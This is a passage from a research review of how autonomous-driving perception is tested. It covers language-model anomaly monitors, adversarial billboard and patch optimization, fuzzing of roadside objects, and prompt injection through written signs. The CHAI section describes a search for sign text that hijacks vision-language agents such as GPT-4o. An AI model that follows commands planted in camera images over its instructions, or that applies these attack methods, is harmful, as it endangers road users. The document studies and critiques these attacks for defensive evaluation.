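Most of these errors came from the descriptions. With correct descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly, and false alarms at real traffic lights fell by about two thirds. Elhafsi and colleagues attribute some of the description errors to the simulator. OWL-ViT was trained on real photographs, and in CARLA's rendered images it sometimes detected things that weren't there. One common mistake was adding "on a billboard" to an object when the scene had no billboard, possibly because the lighting made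 the background look flat. In one image, it labeled a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard.

But the correct descriptions also make the language model's job much easier. A description of a truck carrying a traffic light already identifies the odd combination, so the model only has to judge whether it might cause trouble. The perfect score is therefore an upper limit for this design, and a real car could not reach it without a near-perfect detector.

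Some errors came from the language model. It once flagged "a building by the road" because the building might block the view, although it accepted similar buildings elsewhere. It read "house on the sidewalk" as a house standing in the way. In one billboard observation, OWL-ViT described the picture correctly, but the language model called the observation normal because an autonomous vehicle should be able to recognize and obey stop signs. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed this verdict and the one on the building by the road.

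### Why the hit rate looks better than it is

Elhafsi and colleagues counted hits and false alarms differently. If the monitor gives at least one warning while a billboard is in view, the whole interval counts as one hit. When no anomaly is in view, every observation counts separately. The monitor therefore has several chances to detect each billboard, but every false alarm counts against it.

Suppose a monitor gives warnings at random, with probability *p* per observation. Its chance of at least one warning in *n* observations is

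1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A monitor that raises alarms at random, at the false-alarm rate from the billboard drives (*p* = 0.14), has a 0.78 chance of raising at least one while a billboard is in view for five seconds (*n* = 10). It would get credit for about 12 of the 16 billboards without recognizing any of them.

The language-model monitor still did better than luck, as another warning method in the same study helps show. That method gave false alarms in 30% of observations on the billboard drives, twice the monitor's rate, but caught only 5 of the 16 billboards. Random warnings at that rate would catch so few only if each billboard was in view for about one observation. So either the billboards were visible very briefly or the false alarms came in clusters, and either would make lucky hits rarer than the formula suggests. The study could have resolved this by also counting hits per observation.

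### Two baselines that do not use language

The other method was one of two older techniques that Elhafsi and colleagues ran for comparison. Both are designed to detect when a vision model is given input unlike its training data. The researchers applied them to DETR, an object detector trained on the same photographs as YOLOv8, because its structure suits them better than YOLOv8's does.

SCOD measures how uncertain a neural network's output is. Many slightly different parameter settings would fit the network's training data about equally well. SCOD estimates how much the output for a new image varies among these settings. A large variation means that the training data did not determine the output for that image.

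The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image looks. The detector converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. If ordinary images form a cluster of features with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* (a table of how the features vary together), then the distance of a new image with features *z* is

*d*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary images hardly differ. The researchers fitted several such clusters to images from the nominal drives. For both techniques, they set the warning threshold so that 5 percent of nominal observations would exceed it.

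| Method | Billboards caught (of 16) | Trucks caught (of 19) | Strange objects caught (of 15) | False alarms, nominal drives | False alarms, billboard drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model monitor | 15 | 16 | 15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| SCOD | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The language-model monitor's advantage seems real for this kind of anomaly, although the comparison is not entirely fair. The monitor gave six times as many false alarms on the nominal drives, and the baselines would have caught more with a looser threshold. But on the billboard drives, SCOD's false-alarm rate was close to the monitor's and the Mahalanobis rate was twice as high, and the monitor still caught far more billboards than either.

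This is because a detector can identify the stop sign on the billboard with high confidence, so SCOD detects no uncertainty. The image also looks like any other street with a billboard, so its Mahalanobis distance is small. SCOD did better on the trucks, but apparently by accident. The truck model in CARLA was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the perception system often failed to detect, and SCOD may have been responding to those failures.

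SCOD was far better at catching the object detector's mistakes, which Elhafsi and colleagues tested on the nominal drives. With its threshold loosened, SCOD flagged 0.80 of the mistakes and 0.46 of the correct outputs, while the language-model monitor flagged 0.09 and 0.42. A car would need both kinds of monitor and would get false alarms from each.

### Whether a warning predicts a failure

In the CARLA cases, anomalies and failures nearly always occur together because of the planner's rules. An end-to-end agent might drive past the same billboard without slowing, in which case a warning would correctly identify the anomaly but wrongly predict a failure.

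Elhafsi and colleagues tested a similar monitor outside driving, on a simulated robot arm controlled by CLIPort, a learned model that puts colored blocks into bowls. In 250 runs, they added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The monitor flagged most of these objects, as a person would. But it gave a warning in 113 of the 136 runs that failed (83 percent) and in 103 of the 114 that succeeded (90 percent), so runs with a warning were no more likely to fail. The arm also failed in about 30 percent of runs with no added object, often for no visible reason.

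Robot arms differ from cars, but most current driving agents are also learned models, so the high hit rate on billboards may not carry over to predicting what they will do.

### A faster monitor tested on the same scenes

Written reasoning is also slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) timed answers to questions sent to OpenAI's servers from a small computer of the kind that robots carry. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds per answer on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car moving at 10 meters per second travels 31 meters while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 189 while waiting for GPT-4, so it could have finished a phantom stop before the warning arrived.

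Their solution has two stages. The fast stage doesn't ask the language model for an answer. It uses the model only to turn a scene description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor stores the embeddings *e*ᵢ of ordinary scenes in advance and compares each new embedding *e*ₜ with them. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

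*s*(*e*ₜ) = −maxᵢ (*e*ᵢ · *e*ₜ) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*e*ₜ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. A scene identical to a stored one scores −1, and a higher score means the closest stored scene is less similar. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores that the stored scenes get when each is compared with the rest. In their main tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest scenes instead of one.

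An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a language model reasons about whether the anomaly is dangerous and picks a fallback, such as landing somewhere else. Meanwhile, the planner computes a path to each fallback. All the paths must share the same controls for as long as the model may take to answer, so that the vehicle can still reach whichever fallback the model picks. In 500 simulated drone flights, this method always reached the chosen fallback. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that prepared nothing succeeded in 15 percent. The researchers also flew a real drone with the system, but they did not use it to control a car.

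For driving, they tested only anomaly recognition, using the billboard and truck scenes from 2023. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of ordinary observations that raised no alarm.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 monitor (text) | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model (text) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
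| GPT-4V with written reasoning (image) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Embeddings from CLIP (image) | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Embeddings from CLIP, unfamiliar routes (image) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Mistral's lead over the 2023 monitor is misleading because Mistral's embeddings came from correct scene descriptions, while the 2023 figures came from OWL-ViT's flawed ones. With OWL-ViT's descriptions, Mistral's accuracy was only about 0.70. The 2023 monitor also did much better with correct descriptions. Across the billboard scenes, truck scenes and nominal drives, it caught everything and gave false alarms in about 8% of observations, for a balanced accuracy of 0.96. The embeddings were about as accurate as the older method when both had good descriptions, but they were clearly faster, with Mistral taking about a third of a second.

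The CLIP monitor depends heavily on the scenes stored in its memory. CLIP, a model that links images with text, computes embeddings directly from the camera image, so it doesn't need OWL-ViT. It did well when the memory contained ordinary images from the routes where the anomalies later appeared. When Sinha and colleagues removed those images, the false alarm rate rose from 0.05 to 0.57 because the monitor treated new streets as anomalies. The rate for Mistral, a text-based monitor, also rose, from 0.05 to 0.19, although they write that text-based monitors do not have this problem. These false alarms could be less of a problem for a car that drives only a few fixed routes than for one that goes anywhere.

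### What a car should do after a warning

Sinha and colleagues treat every anomaly in the CARLA scenes as one that calls for a safety intervention. Landing elsewhere is a sensible response for a drone whose landing site is blocked, but a car approaching a billboard should keep driving. If the fallback is to brake or pull over, a correct warning leads to the unnecessary stop that the monitor was supposed to prevent.

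The monitor would instead have to make the planner ignore that sign, which makes its false alarms far more dangerous. Sinha and colleagues found that OWL-ViT's most common kind of mistake on the CARLA images was labeling a real stop sign as a picture of one. A planner that acted on that label would drive through the intersection without stopping. It seems safer to have the monitor alert a human supervisor, or to let it overrule a sign only if a second source, such as a road map, also shows no sign there.

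### Monitors tested on real images

CARLA's rendering caused many of the monitor's errors, so real photographs might give better results. Loukas and colleagues tried nearly the same design, OWL-ViT followed by a language model, on their twelve real scenes. For the truck with stop-sign graphics, four language models received the same description, "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs", which the researchers had written for that scene. The models reported an anomaly with confidence of 95, 90, 45 and 14 percent. The researchers did not include ordinary scenes, so a monitor that flagged everything would have looked just as good.

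*SAVANT* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) removes the step that limits both of these designs by giving the image itself to a vision-language model, which can then detect a combination that nobody listed in advance. When simply asked whether a scene was anomalous, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used for most tests, found only 62 percent of the anomalies.

They therefore split the task into five queries. In the first four, the model describes in turn the street, the infrastructure (such as signs and signals), the movable objects, and the environment (such as weather and light). In the fifth, it receives the image again with all four descriptions and classifies whether anything is out of place. With this procedure and automatically tuned prompts, Gemini found 90 percent of the anomalies and classified 88 percent of all images correctly.

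Five queries per image take time, so Brusnicki and colleagues used the procedure to label training data for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. After training, this model needed only one query per image, found 91 percent of the anomalies and classified 94 percent of 1,020 test images correctly. Before training, its accuracy was 55 percent, barely better than guessing, since half the images were anomalous.

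These are strong results on real photographs, but the labels deserve some caution. Gemini produced the first version using the same procedure, and two people reviewed and corrected it. The smaller model was trained on one part of this collection and tested on another, so any bias the reviewers left in would raise its score. The definition of an anomaly is also broad. About 61 percent of the reviewed images contained one, often an unusual vehicle or bad visibility, and there is no separate result for pictured signs.

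The base rate matters even more in practice. The trained model's figures imply about 16 false alarms among the 510 ordinary test images, or 3 percent, which is about one every 16 seconds at two images a second. If one image in a thousand contained a real anomaly, only about 3 percent of the alarms would be correct. The model would also have to run faster. Before training, it took an average of 4.2 seconds per query, about eight times the 2023 monitor's half-second interval.

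All of these monitors answer a yes-or-no question. Adejumo and colleagues instead asked models for the correct driving action, and the best model gave exactly the expected action in fewer than half of the clips. The scenes were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but recognizing an odd scene now seems easier than choosing the right response to it.

### AnoVox and recordings made in CARLA

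Researchers also use CARLA to produce recordings for testing anomaly detectors. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) was the largest collection of these when it was published. It contains camera and lidar data from 20-second drives, recorded ten times a second, with labels that mark exactly which parts of each image and lidar scan belong to the anomaly. Its 178 anomalous objects include 33 animals, 53 household items and 67 oddities such as statues and Pokémon figures. In other recordings, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

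The CLIP results raise the question of what a monitor should count as normal. In AnoVox, Bogdoll and colleagues define normality by the training data, which covers the car and its sensors, its driving style, the towns, weather and times of day, and the other road users. They supply recordings that follow this definition, so every detector can be trained on the same data. They can also leave a town out of the training data to test whether a detector flags a new place as an anomaly.

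Most of their objects are strange in themselves, like the elephants in the 2023 dataset, so a good score on AnoVox does not show that a detector would catch a stop sign on a billboard. AnoVox also does not test driving. The ego vehicle follows a set route, and the software turns the traffic lights along it green so that the car reaches the object in time, and redirects other cars that might get stuck behind the object. The ego vehicle then runs into the object, and the simulator computes a realistic collision.

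## Images and object placements found by optimization or search

Researchers chose the billboards, trucks and elephants in the earlier tests by hand. A program can also find misleading images or object placements. It can optimize the pixels of an image until a vision model makes a mistake, or it can search over where to place ordinary objects, such as bins and benches, beside the road without changing their appearance.

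The two methods need different access to the car's software. Pixel optimization usually uses the gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would change the model's output. Computing the gradient requires the model's internal parameters. Searching over object positions only requires running the driving agent many times and observing what the car does.

### An image that works from many viewpoints

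In its basic form, pixel optimization alters one picture until a classifier gives it a chosen wrong label. The result often works only for that exact picture. If the camera moves, or the light changes, the classifier may give the right label again. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* set out to fix this. In it, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) built the changes of view into the optimization itself, a method they called expectation over transformation. The program looks for the altered image *x*′ that maximizes

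E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))] − *λ* E[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the original image and *x*′ is the altered one.
- *t* is one way in which a camera might receive the image, for example rotated, further away, darker or with added noise. *t*(*x*′) is the altered image as the camera receives it.
- E is the average over many such *t*, drawn at random from a distribution *T* that the researcher chooses.
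- *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label *y*.
- *d* measures how different the altered and original images look under the same *t*, and *λ* sets how much that difference counts against the result.

The first term rewards an image that misleads the classifier on average over all the views, and the second keeps the image close to the original. Checking every possible view is impossible, so at each step the program picks a few at random and adjusts the pixels in the direction that most improves the objective across them.

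Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs in this way and showed each to a standard classifier of the time under 1,000 new random transformations. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label an average of 96.4 percent of the time. They also 3D-printed two objects with optimized surfaces and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labeled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59.

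The researchers had to approximate the real range of views, because nobody can model every effect of light, printing and camera noise. They also found that a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the image, so a roadside picture that has to work from both 10 and 100 feet away, at noon and at dusk, is hard to disguise.

An adversarial patch does not need to resemble anything, so its designer can drop the second term. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, write the objective for a patch *p* as the maximum of

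E[*L*(*f*(*A*(*o*, *p*; *s*)), *y*)]

Here *s* is the position and direction of the camera, *o* is the image it takes from there, and *A* projects the patch into that image with the right perspective. *f* is the vision model, *y* is now the correct answer, and *L* measures how far the model's output is from *y*. The average runs over camera positions.

The average is necessary because the billboard's size and angle change in the camera's pictures as the car moves. At 20 miles per hour, a car covers the last 100 feet before a billboard in 3.4 seconds, and a camera that takes 30 pictures per second takes about 100 in that time. If the billboard misleads the model in only one of them, the error lasts a thirtieth of a second and the next picture can correct it.

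Successive views can also help the defender. Wu and colleagues trained a model that combines views from several positions and selects the next viewpoint. They report that it cut the average success rate of unfamiliar attacks by 95 percent in face recognition and object detection. A car also gets successive views as it moves, but it cannot choose them freely because it has to follow the road.

### DeepBillboard and its physical tests

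In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to roadside advertising. Their target was a steering model, a neural network that turns a single camera image into a steering angle. They recorded videos of real drives past a billboard instead of simulating random views. They then optimized a single pattern across all the recorded images to push the steering to one side in as many of them as possible, using only colors that a printer can reproduce.

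Zhou and colleagues first inserted patterns digitally into seven scenes from public driving recordings and tested four steering models. One model's average error was above 16.7 degrees in every scene, while that of another, Dave_V3, ranged from 0.44 to 25 degrees. They attribute Dave_V3's resistance partly to its training on images cropped to the road surface, so that it learned little from objects beside the road.

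For the physical tests, the researchers put up a six-by-four-foot billboard next to a straight campus road. They recorded slow drives past it, optimized a pattern for those recordings, pasted the printed pattern on the billboard and drove past again at 20 miles per hour. For each lighting condition, they made one pattern to turn the steering left and one to turn it right. The table compares the average steering error they expected from the first recordings with the average error they measured in the second.

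| Light and direction | Expected error | Measured error | Measured as share of expected | Images with an error above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 38% | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 77% | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 63% | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 32% | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 50% | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 56% | 26% |

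In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best pattern reached 77 percent of its expected effect, and the average was about half. These results do not support their statement that the measured error was in many cases only slightly smaller than the expected one. Printing and changing light probably caused some of the shortfall. The optimization may also have contributed, because a pattern fitted to particular recordings can be expected to do worse on new ones.

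The researchers consider values above the 19.8-degree threshold in the last column dangerous. At 20 miles per hour, a car that heads 19.8 degrees off course for a third of a second drifts one meter sideways. This calculation treats the change of direction as immediate, but a real car turns gradually, so the actual drift would probably be smaller. Of 900 images, 268 exceeded the threshold. If the six videos were about equally long, more than half of those 268 images came from one test, the left-turning pattern at dusk.

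In this open-loop test on a real road, a person drove and the researchers fed the recording to the steering model afterward. The study shows that a printed pattern can still mislead the model when filmed by a real camera. It doesn't show whether a car would have left its lane, because the first small swerve would have changed every later image. Zhou and colleagues tried to account for this by also optimizing on recordings of drives slightly to the left and right of the lane's center.

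### From single images to simulated drives

In *Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2020) painted black lines on the road in CARLA and let end-to-end agents drive over them, so a steering error could grow into a lane departure or a crash. They described each line with a few numbers, such as position and angle, instead of optimizing thousands of pixels. To choose the most promising lines to try next, they used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical estimate from completed drives.

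Right turns were by far the easiest to disrupt, while driving straight was fairly robust. The researchers found signs in the network's internal activity that it responded to the painted lines partly as if they were a curb or barrier of the kind it usually saw in left turns. It then steered left when it should have turned right. The agents in this study and the steering models in *DeepBillboard* are several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

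Many early evaluations pasted a patch into a finished image, which leaves out the scene's light and shadow. Later work had the simulator render the patch as part of the scene. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022) describes a tool that places a green rectangle in a CARLA scene and applies the patch to it as a texture before rendering. An evaluation from GARD, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, had tested only pasted patches, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) changed it to use rendered ones. The released GARD images lacked the data needed to render anything new, so the researchers built 20 similar scenes.

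Researchers also stopped assuming that the attacker has the exact model under test. They optimize a patch on a substitute model and hope that it causes the same error in the tested one. For the pedestrians' T-shirts in *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues trained on 1,213 CARLA images, taken with camera settings modeled on an agent's public training data. Wong and colleagues tested complete agents from the CARLA Leaderboard instead of single models.

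Another improvement is to compare optimized patches with unoptimized ones. Any large, bright rectangle on the back of a truck might disturb a detector, regardless of its pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore includes plain gray, plain white and random-noise patches in its tests on digital images. The optimization accounts only for the accuracy lost beyond what a plain patch causes. The study also rendered optimized patches on trucks in CARLA and ran a detector on images from several viewpoints, but it did not have an agent drive past the trucks.

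### CARLA-GeAR and what a dataset can measure

Collections of images are still the most common way to test patches, because they take few resources to use and give every model the same input. *CARLA-GeAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that generates such collections automatically. The tool sets up scenes in CARLA, renders a patch on a billboard or the back of a truck, and saves the camera images with the correct answers, which the simulator provides exactly.

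The CARLA-GeAR project page lists four tasks that the images can test. In semantic segmentation, a model labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. In 2D object detection, it draws boxes around objects. In stereo 3D detection, it uses two cameras to locate objects in space, and in monocular depth estimation, it estimates the distance of every pixel from one camera. Labeling these distances by hand would be almost impossible, so exact answers from a simulator are especially useful for depth estimation.

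A tester can use a dataset of this kind to measure model-level effects, which are errors in the output of a single perception or prediction model. For example, the tester can compute how much a patch on a truck distorts a model's estimate of the distance to that truck. The tester can also compare several defenses fairly by running them on the same images. A fair comparison would be difficult on drives, because each one turns out differently.

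A model's error on a set of images doesn't measure system-level effects, which are changes in what the vehicle does. Suppose a patch makes a truck look ten meters farther away than it is. A car with radar may never rely on that estimate. Another car might brake late, and a third might brake late but still have enough room. The images and the model's error are the same in all three cases. Even a large loss of accuracy may be harmless if it affects the part of the scene behind a billboard, while a brief error about the car ahead could matter a great deal.

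### An altered stop sign in CARLA

Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the face of a CARLA stop sign with altered versions and tested whether a simulated car still stopped. They drew the patterns by hand in an image editor rather than optimizing them, imitating patterns from four earlier papers. The detector gave the normal sign a score of 75 percent and each of the five altered signs a lower score. They used the lowest-scoring sign in the driving tests.

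The car accelerated to 85 kilometers per hour and held that speed until the detector's confidence score for a stop sign passed a threshold. It then braked with constant force. It stopped about 4 meters before the normal sign and about 10 meters past the altered one.

The altered sign therefore delayed the stop but did not prevent it. A car braking with the same force from the same speed needs the same distance, so the extra 14.6 meters must come from later detection, a delay of about 0.6 seconds at 85 kilometers per hour.

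The effect of losing 0.6 seconds depends entirely on the braking rule, which Martinez and colleagues wrote for the test. A car that approached the sign at 50 kilometers per hour, or started with more distance to spare, could have lost the same 0.6 seconds and still stopped in time. The result applies to a detector combined with one simple braking rule, and most driving agents brake differently.

Their first defense changes only the rule. The car estimates its distance *d* to the sign from the sign's height in the image, then calculates the deceleration it needs,

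*a* = *v*² / (2*d*)

where *v* is its speed. It brakes harder the closer the sign is. The second defense adds a side camera that triggers full braking when it detects the sign. With the altered sign in place, the car stopped 7 meters before it with the first defense and 3 meters before it with the second.

The stops were harsh. In a later test on the same map with both defenses, the car took 2.7 seconds to stop. If it was again going 85 kilometers per hour, it decelerated at an average of almost 9 meters per second squared, more than twice Bench2Drive's comfort limit. On a real road, a following driver might not react in time.

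The later test also raises a doubt about the first. The car began braking 39.1 meters from the normal sign and 38.0 meters from the altered one, a difference of about a meter, and in one of the five sign placements it braked earlier for the altered sign. Braking harder does not help a camera detect a sign sooner. Unless the side camera explains the smaller difference, the 14.6 meters in the first test may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs. Martinez and colleagues give only one stopping position for each condition, so a reader cannot tell. Ten runs with each sign would have settled the question, and a sign with random scribbles would have shown whether the published patterns matter.

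### Searching over where ordinary objects stand

Fuzzing is a long-established way to test software by feeding it many varied inputs, watching for failures, and building new inputs from the most promising ones. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied fuzzing to street furniture. Their program, TrashFuzz, changes only the type, position and rotation of ordinary objects such as trash bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants, none of which has a patch or an odd shape.

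The tested agent was Apollo 7.0, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It drove in LGSVL, a simulator built on the Unity game engine, because Apollo connects directly to LGSVL.

TrashFuzz discards any arrangement of objects that breaks one of 12 placement rules, because an unrestricted search would soon put a bin in the middle of the lane, where stopping is the correct response. Sun and colleagues based the rules on Singapore's regulations for public streets and trees and on the guidelines of three waste companies. For example, trees must stand at least 3 meters from a lamp post, bins must not block a road or footpath, and a bin's wheels and handles must face away from the road. When objects were placed at random, 56 percent of arrangements with one object were valid, but only 1.6 percent of those with seven were.

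The program also needs a measure of how close the car came to doing something wrong, since a plain "law broken" or "law kept" gives a search no direction. Sun and colleagues used Chinese traffic laws written as formulas that yield a number, called the robustness. For the rule that speed must always stay below 100 kilometers per hour, the robustness of a drive is

*ρ* = min over all times *τ* of (100 − speed at *τ*)

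A car that peaks at 90 has a robustness of 10. A value of zero or less means that the car broke the law. After each drive, TrashFuzz changes the objects one at a time, repeats the drive with each change, and calculates how much the robustness changed relative to the size of the change. The next round is based on the change that had the strongest effect. The procedure does not use the internals of Apollo's neural networks.

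Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws that the simulator could test. In most cases it hesitated or failed to proceed. Its perception sometimes classified a bin as a pedestrian or bicycle, so the car waited for it to cross. It could also mistake two bins close together for one vehicle. This is the same kind of error as a phantom stop at a billboard, although the bins had no pictures on them.

In the most dangerous case, a few objects in particular places overloaded Apollo's traffic-light module, which then output green when the light was red. Overload depends on computing power as well as on the scene, so this finding may not carry over to other hardware. Sun and colleagues ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines to reduce the risk of an artificial slowdown, and repeated each problem at least three times, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out effects of the test setup.

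The count of 15 laws also needs a baseline for how Apollo behaves without added objects. Sun and colleagues provide one for a finer count, which divides the laws into 82 specific ways of breaking them. With seven objects, the search found 19.75 of these on average over four rounds, and with one object it found 13.25. With no added objects, Apollo committed 7. More than a third of the violations found with seven objects might therefore have happened without them.

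The search method made a smaller difference. LawBreaker, an older fuzzer, reached 18.25 with seven objects when restricted to the same objects and rules. Single rounds varied between 15 and 23, so the advantage of 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues also placed objects at random in front of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in CARLA. Its perception system misclassified a bin, a mailbox and a pine tree as pedestrians in some positions. The researchers checked only the labels, not whether Autoware would have broken a law.

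### Searching over weather and traffic

In *ANTI-CARLA*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a framework that searches over driving conditions in CARLA and leaves the roadside unchanged. It can vary the weather and simulate sensor faults such as a blocked camera, although the published experiments varied only cloud, rain, time of day and traffic.

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested Learning by Cheating, an agent named for its training method. A teacher program first learned to drive using privileged information, and the agent then learned to imitate the teacher from camera images alone. The agent had scored perfectly on CARLA's original benchmark. The researchers gave it 100 short drives in each of two towns and counted a drive as failed if the car crashed, committed an infraction or did not finish.

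A random method drew the value of each condition independently. A guided method did the same until a drive went badly, then tried similar conditions. The agent failed 17 of 100 drives in one town and 13 in the other with the random method, and 27 and 21 with the guided method. The random method's failures were scattered, while the guided method's formed clusters, mostly in heavy rain and at dusk, which made their causes easier to guess.

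The guided search is better for an engineer with limited time, since it found 48 failures in 200 drives instead of 30. But a comparison between agents needs the same drives for each. If the guided search picked separate conditions for each agent, their failure totals would depend as much on the search as on the driving. On the 100 random drives in the second town, another agent, Transfuser, failed 23 times, compared with 13 for Learning by Cheating. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, and Transfuser had far fewer collisions.

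### Why a failure found by search has no frequency

The agent in *ANTI-CARLA* was the same in both sets of drives, yet its failure rate rose by more than half when the selection method changed. To estimate how often a car fails on the road, a tester would have to calculate

failure rate = Σ *p*(*s*) *F*(*s*)

where *s* is a scene, *p*(*s*) is the share of real drives in which it occurs, and *F*(*s*) is 1 if the car fails there and 0 if it does not. A search establishes that *F* is 1 for certain scenes. It picks scenes because they are likely to cause failure, so the share of failures among them says nothing about *p*.

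Statisticians can correct for a biased selection of scenes by weighting each scene according to how common it is in reality. Weather records would supply rough weights for rain and darkness. Even the random drives in *ANTI-CARLA* would need these weights, because the program drew every level of rain equally often, while some levels are more common than others in real weather. But nobody knows how common a particular arrangement of five bins and a bench is.

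A tester can at least find out how much a failure depends on the objects' exact positions by running the drive again with each object shifted slightly. Suppose Apollo waits forever at a junction with a bin at a certain spot. If moving the bin by 10 centimeters removes the problem, hardly any real street will reproduce it. If the car waits wherever the bin stands within several meters, many streets will. Repeating the same arrangement three times, as Sun and colleagues did, confirms that the failure is real but doesn't distinguish between these cases.

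No advertiser will print an optimized image by accident. A vehicle will meet one only if somebody decides to put it up, and simulation cannot estimate the chance of that. A model's weakness against such an image is also poor evidence of how it reacts to ordinary advertisements, including those that show a stop sign.

A search that finds no violation is just as hard to interpret. TrashFuzz stopped after at most 620 drives per round, and Apollo never broke nine of the 24 laws. Apollo may obey those nine reliably, or a longer search might have found an arrangement of bins that made it break one of them.

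## Written instructions on signs and driving models that read

Unlike an optimized patch, a written sign can mislead an agent that reads it correctly. Agents built on vision-language models have this weakness because the same model processes both their instructions and the camera image.

### How words on a sign reach the decision

According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo combines camera images, the car's recent movements and a written prompt into a single sequence of tokens, the small units that a language model processes. It continues the sequence with a written explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network then uses the model's internal record of the whole sequence, including the images, to compute the car's acceleration and the curve of its path.

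The model can distinguish image tokens from prompt tokens, but no rule in this design gives text on a billboard less authority than the developer's instructions. The model has to learn that in training. Security researchers call the resulting attack prompt injection. An outsider places text where a language model will read it, and the model follows that text instead of its instructions.

Some models seem to have learned better than others to distinguish instructions in images from instructions in plain text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that plain-text attacks were about five times as effective as attacks written into images against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about twice as effective against Anthropic's Claude. Qwen3-VL and Mistral were about equally vulnerable to both.

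Prompt injection through a camera is related to the older typographic attack, in which a written label on an object makes a model misidentify that object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark on which such labels reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 percent. Unlike a false label, which produces a wrong description of the scene, a false command can produce a wrong action even when the description is right.

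### The CHAI study

The most detailed test of false commands is *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where "embodied AI" means AI that controls a physical machine. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the open-weights InternVL2.5 with 8 billion parameters.

For the driving task, the researchers took their questions from DriveLM, a published method in which a model looks at six camera images, answers questions about the scene and then names an action, such as braking or turning left. They digitally pasted the signs into photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The driving task did not use a simulator, although Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, described a simulated automotive test environment. The study used CARLA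 only to make aerial pictures for its drone tasks.

The attacker in this study can put up a sign, knows the agent's prompt and can try out signs on the model beforehand, but has no access to its internals. The attacker's program looks for the sign *π* that maximizes

Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*p*, *g*(*I*ᵢ; *π*)) = *y*ᵢ]

Here *I*ᵢ is one of several photographs, *g* adds the sign to it, *p* is the agent's prompt, *f* is the model and *y*ᵢ is the action the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that action and 0 otherwise. A language model first proposes a short list of phrases, given which earlier ones failed. A random search then tries combinations of phrase and color, concentrating on those that work best.

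Summing results over several photographs when fitting a sign favors signs that work from more than one view. In a drone-landing task, signs fitted to a single view succeeded in 84 percent of cases on that view but 48 percent on new images. A sign fitted to many views succeeded in 73 percent of cases on those views and 71 percent on new images.

The table gives the percentage of images for which the model chose the attacker's action. The search had not used any of the images.

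| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone searching for a police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

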